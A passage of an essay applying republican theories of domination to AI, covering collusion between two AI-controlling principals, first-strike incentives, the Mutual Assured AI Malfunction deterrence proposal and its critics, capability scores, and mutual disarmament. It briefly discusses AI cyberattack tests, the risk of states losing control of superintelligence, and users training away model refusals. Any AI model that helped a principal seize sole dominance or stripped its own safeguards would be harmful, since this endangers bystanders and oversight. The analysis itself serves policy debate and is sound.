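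A and B might instead agree to act against residents only when both approve. Neither then meets the test for domination alone, but together they resemble the nine-member board, which dominates people even if no member does. Lovett and Pettit's reply about the jogger and her neighbours gives little reason to think C is free from domination, because A has only one possible partner, already knows who it is, and can easily contact them.

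C may be unable to tell whether she is protected or A and B are colluding. In both cases nobody attacks her, and A and B speak politely about the residents. She would find out only if one of them gave the order, by keeping or losing her account. If the firms had to publish their agreements and every order they give their systems, she could find out earlier.

### When attack outpaces defence

All of this assumes that A and B can block an attack or retaliate. In the Wild West they can't, because whoever shoots first wins. If A's system could disable B's before B reacted, A wouldn't have to fear retaliation, and vice versa.

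Even principals who want peace may then attack. Suppose a principal who strikes first loses 20, through damage and disgrace, and one who is struck loses 100. Waiting is better only if the rival is less than 20% likely to strike. Once A thinks B is more likely than that to strike, A does better by striking first. B can work this out, so A's fear of B gives B more reason to fear A, and the same holds in reverse. If a victim could always retaliate, a principal who struck first would also lose 100, and waiting would never be worse than striking.

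This changes A and B's prospects more than it changes the verdict on them. On Schmidt's view, they dominate each other whether or not they can retaliate, though more completely when neither can. But a balance that favors whoever moves first is likely to end with one principal in charge of both the loser and the residents. How reassuring the rivalry is therefore depends partly on how long it would last.

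C's protection suffers directly. If B can't block an attack on her in time, B can only threaten to punish A. During the Cold War, Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris, and C has more reason to doubt B. A knows that retaliating would expose B to a war over one resident's bank account.

Defences that stop only some attacks are also a problem, because an attacker who can keep trying will often get through eventually. A and B can afford the kind of fully hardened defences that GPT-6 Astra failed to break in Irregular's tests. C mostly relies on whatever defences her bank, phone company and doctor have bought, so the balance between A and B could last long after it had stopped protecting her.

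### Deterrence between AI powers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known policy proposal of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by bombing data centres.

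AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and everyone's security if it loses control. Rivals have reason to intervene in both cases, and the threat of intervention may be enough to deter the project. If the system is fully obedient, only the danger from a state that keeps control remains, and for republicans this is the director's case with a government in place of the director.

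A state following MAIM stops a rival from acquiring the power at all, whereas a nuclear power punishes an attack after it happens. In Andreas Schmidt's terms, MAIM is preventive or abortive control, and it would keep one government from becoming everybody's master. Lawfare's introduction to an interview with Hendrycks describes great powers that might sabotage each other's AI rather than risk "unilateral domination".

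The threat of sabotage does much less for C. A government whose rivals have agreed to tolerate its present systems could still use them to close the accounts of its critics at home. Rivals resort to sabotage when their own survival is threatened, and the silencing of a few thousand citizens elsewhere rarely threatens it. The residents of a small country with no such systems would depend on several powerful governments at once, as C does between two principals who protect only themselves. The ability to sabotage is also an uncontrolled power to interfere. If A's hospitals and banks run on the data centres that B might attack, B has power over their patients and customers, who had no part in A's project.

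Critics doubt that MAIM would even keep the peace between the powers. *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* argues that it doesn't produce a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by departing alone. Two nuclear states that can destroy each other gain nothing by launching, but a state that crosses the line in AI unnoticed may win everything. Each state therefore has reason to hide its own progress and to strike its rival on thin evidence. The essay argues that this uncertainty would make miscalculation more likely.

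A rival could easily sabotage states that had done nothing unusual, because a bid for dominance is much harder to recognise than a missile launch. If one large project in ten were a real bid for dominance, and a rival's spies flagged 80% of the real bids and 20% of the ordinary projects, then out of 100 projects they would flag 8 real bids and 18 ordinary ones. If the rival sabotaged every flagged project, more than two-thirds of the sabotage would hit ordinary projects.

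Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to their critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage even if nobody recommended it, because no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. They think the task is to find measures that stabilise the threat. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that rejecting the paper would prevent sabotage, but it doesn't show that the stabilising measures would work. The critics' point about hidden progress also stands until states can see enough of one another's projects to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary training run.

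### How close the rivals are now

The leading developers are fairly close on general tests of ability. Artificial Analysis, which combines many such tests into one score called the Intelligence Index, gave both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 when it announced version 4.3 of the index in September 2026. Later that month, its page on Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 listed a score of 58. Models that anyone can download are further behind, but not far. Xiaomi claims 46.3 for its best one, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). In one of AISI's simulated network attacks this spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as the first version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

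These figures make it less likely that one developer is already beyond the reach of all the others. But they are weak evidence that anyone's power is checked, for reasons mostly unrelated to the scores.

Public test results describe models that developers have released or shown to testers, and a developer may have a stronger one in-house. Two firms with the same model can also differ greatly in how many copies they can run, so one could attack ten thousand accounts while the other was still defending a thousand. A small gap can matter a great deal if the side that moves first wins. At the doubling time that AISI estimated in February, a three-month lead would let one system complete cyber tasks about one and a half times as long as the other's. No public test measures whether that lead is enough to get past the other's defences.

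More importantly, similar scores don't make anyone willing to protect C. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers, and neither has committed to blocking orders that the other's customers give against third parties. They mostly wouldn't hear of such orders. Judging by the scores alone, C is closer to a bystander between two principals who protect only themselves.

Downloadable models could help C defend herself, but they could also give her more people to fear. Her bank could use one to find its own weaknesses before A does, without depending on B or on any developer's goodwill. However, anyone who downloads such a model can train away its refusals, so every capable user is a possible principal. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI systems able to do the work of hackers and virologists would lower the barriers for rogue actors, and they want states to keep dangerous capabilities from such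 people. If states succeed, C will have fewer people to fear but will be no better able to resist those who remain.

Schmidt prefers reducing power to equalising it, which suggests another solution. A and B could both give up the means of reaching people's accounts, for example by leaving the banks free to refuse their systems and strong enough to keep them out. Close rivals have some reason to agree to this, since neither can be confident of winning a race and each would be safer from the other. Each would also want proof that the other had disconnected, because a principal who cheated would become the only one with the power. Inspectors could check for a hidden connection to a bank more easily than for a hidden ability in a model. Nobody could sign the agreement for models that people have already downloaded, so the banks would have to rely on their own defences against those.
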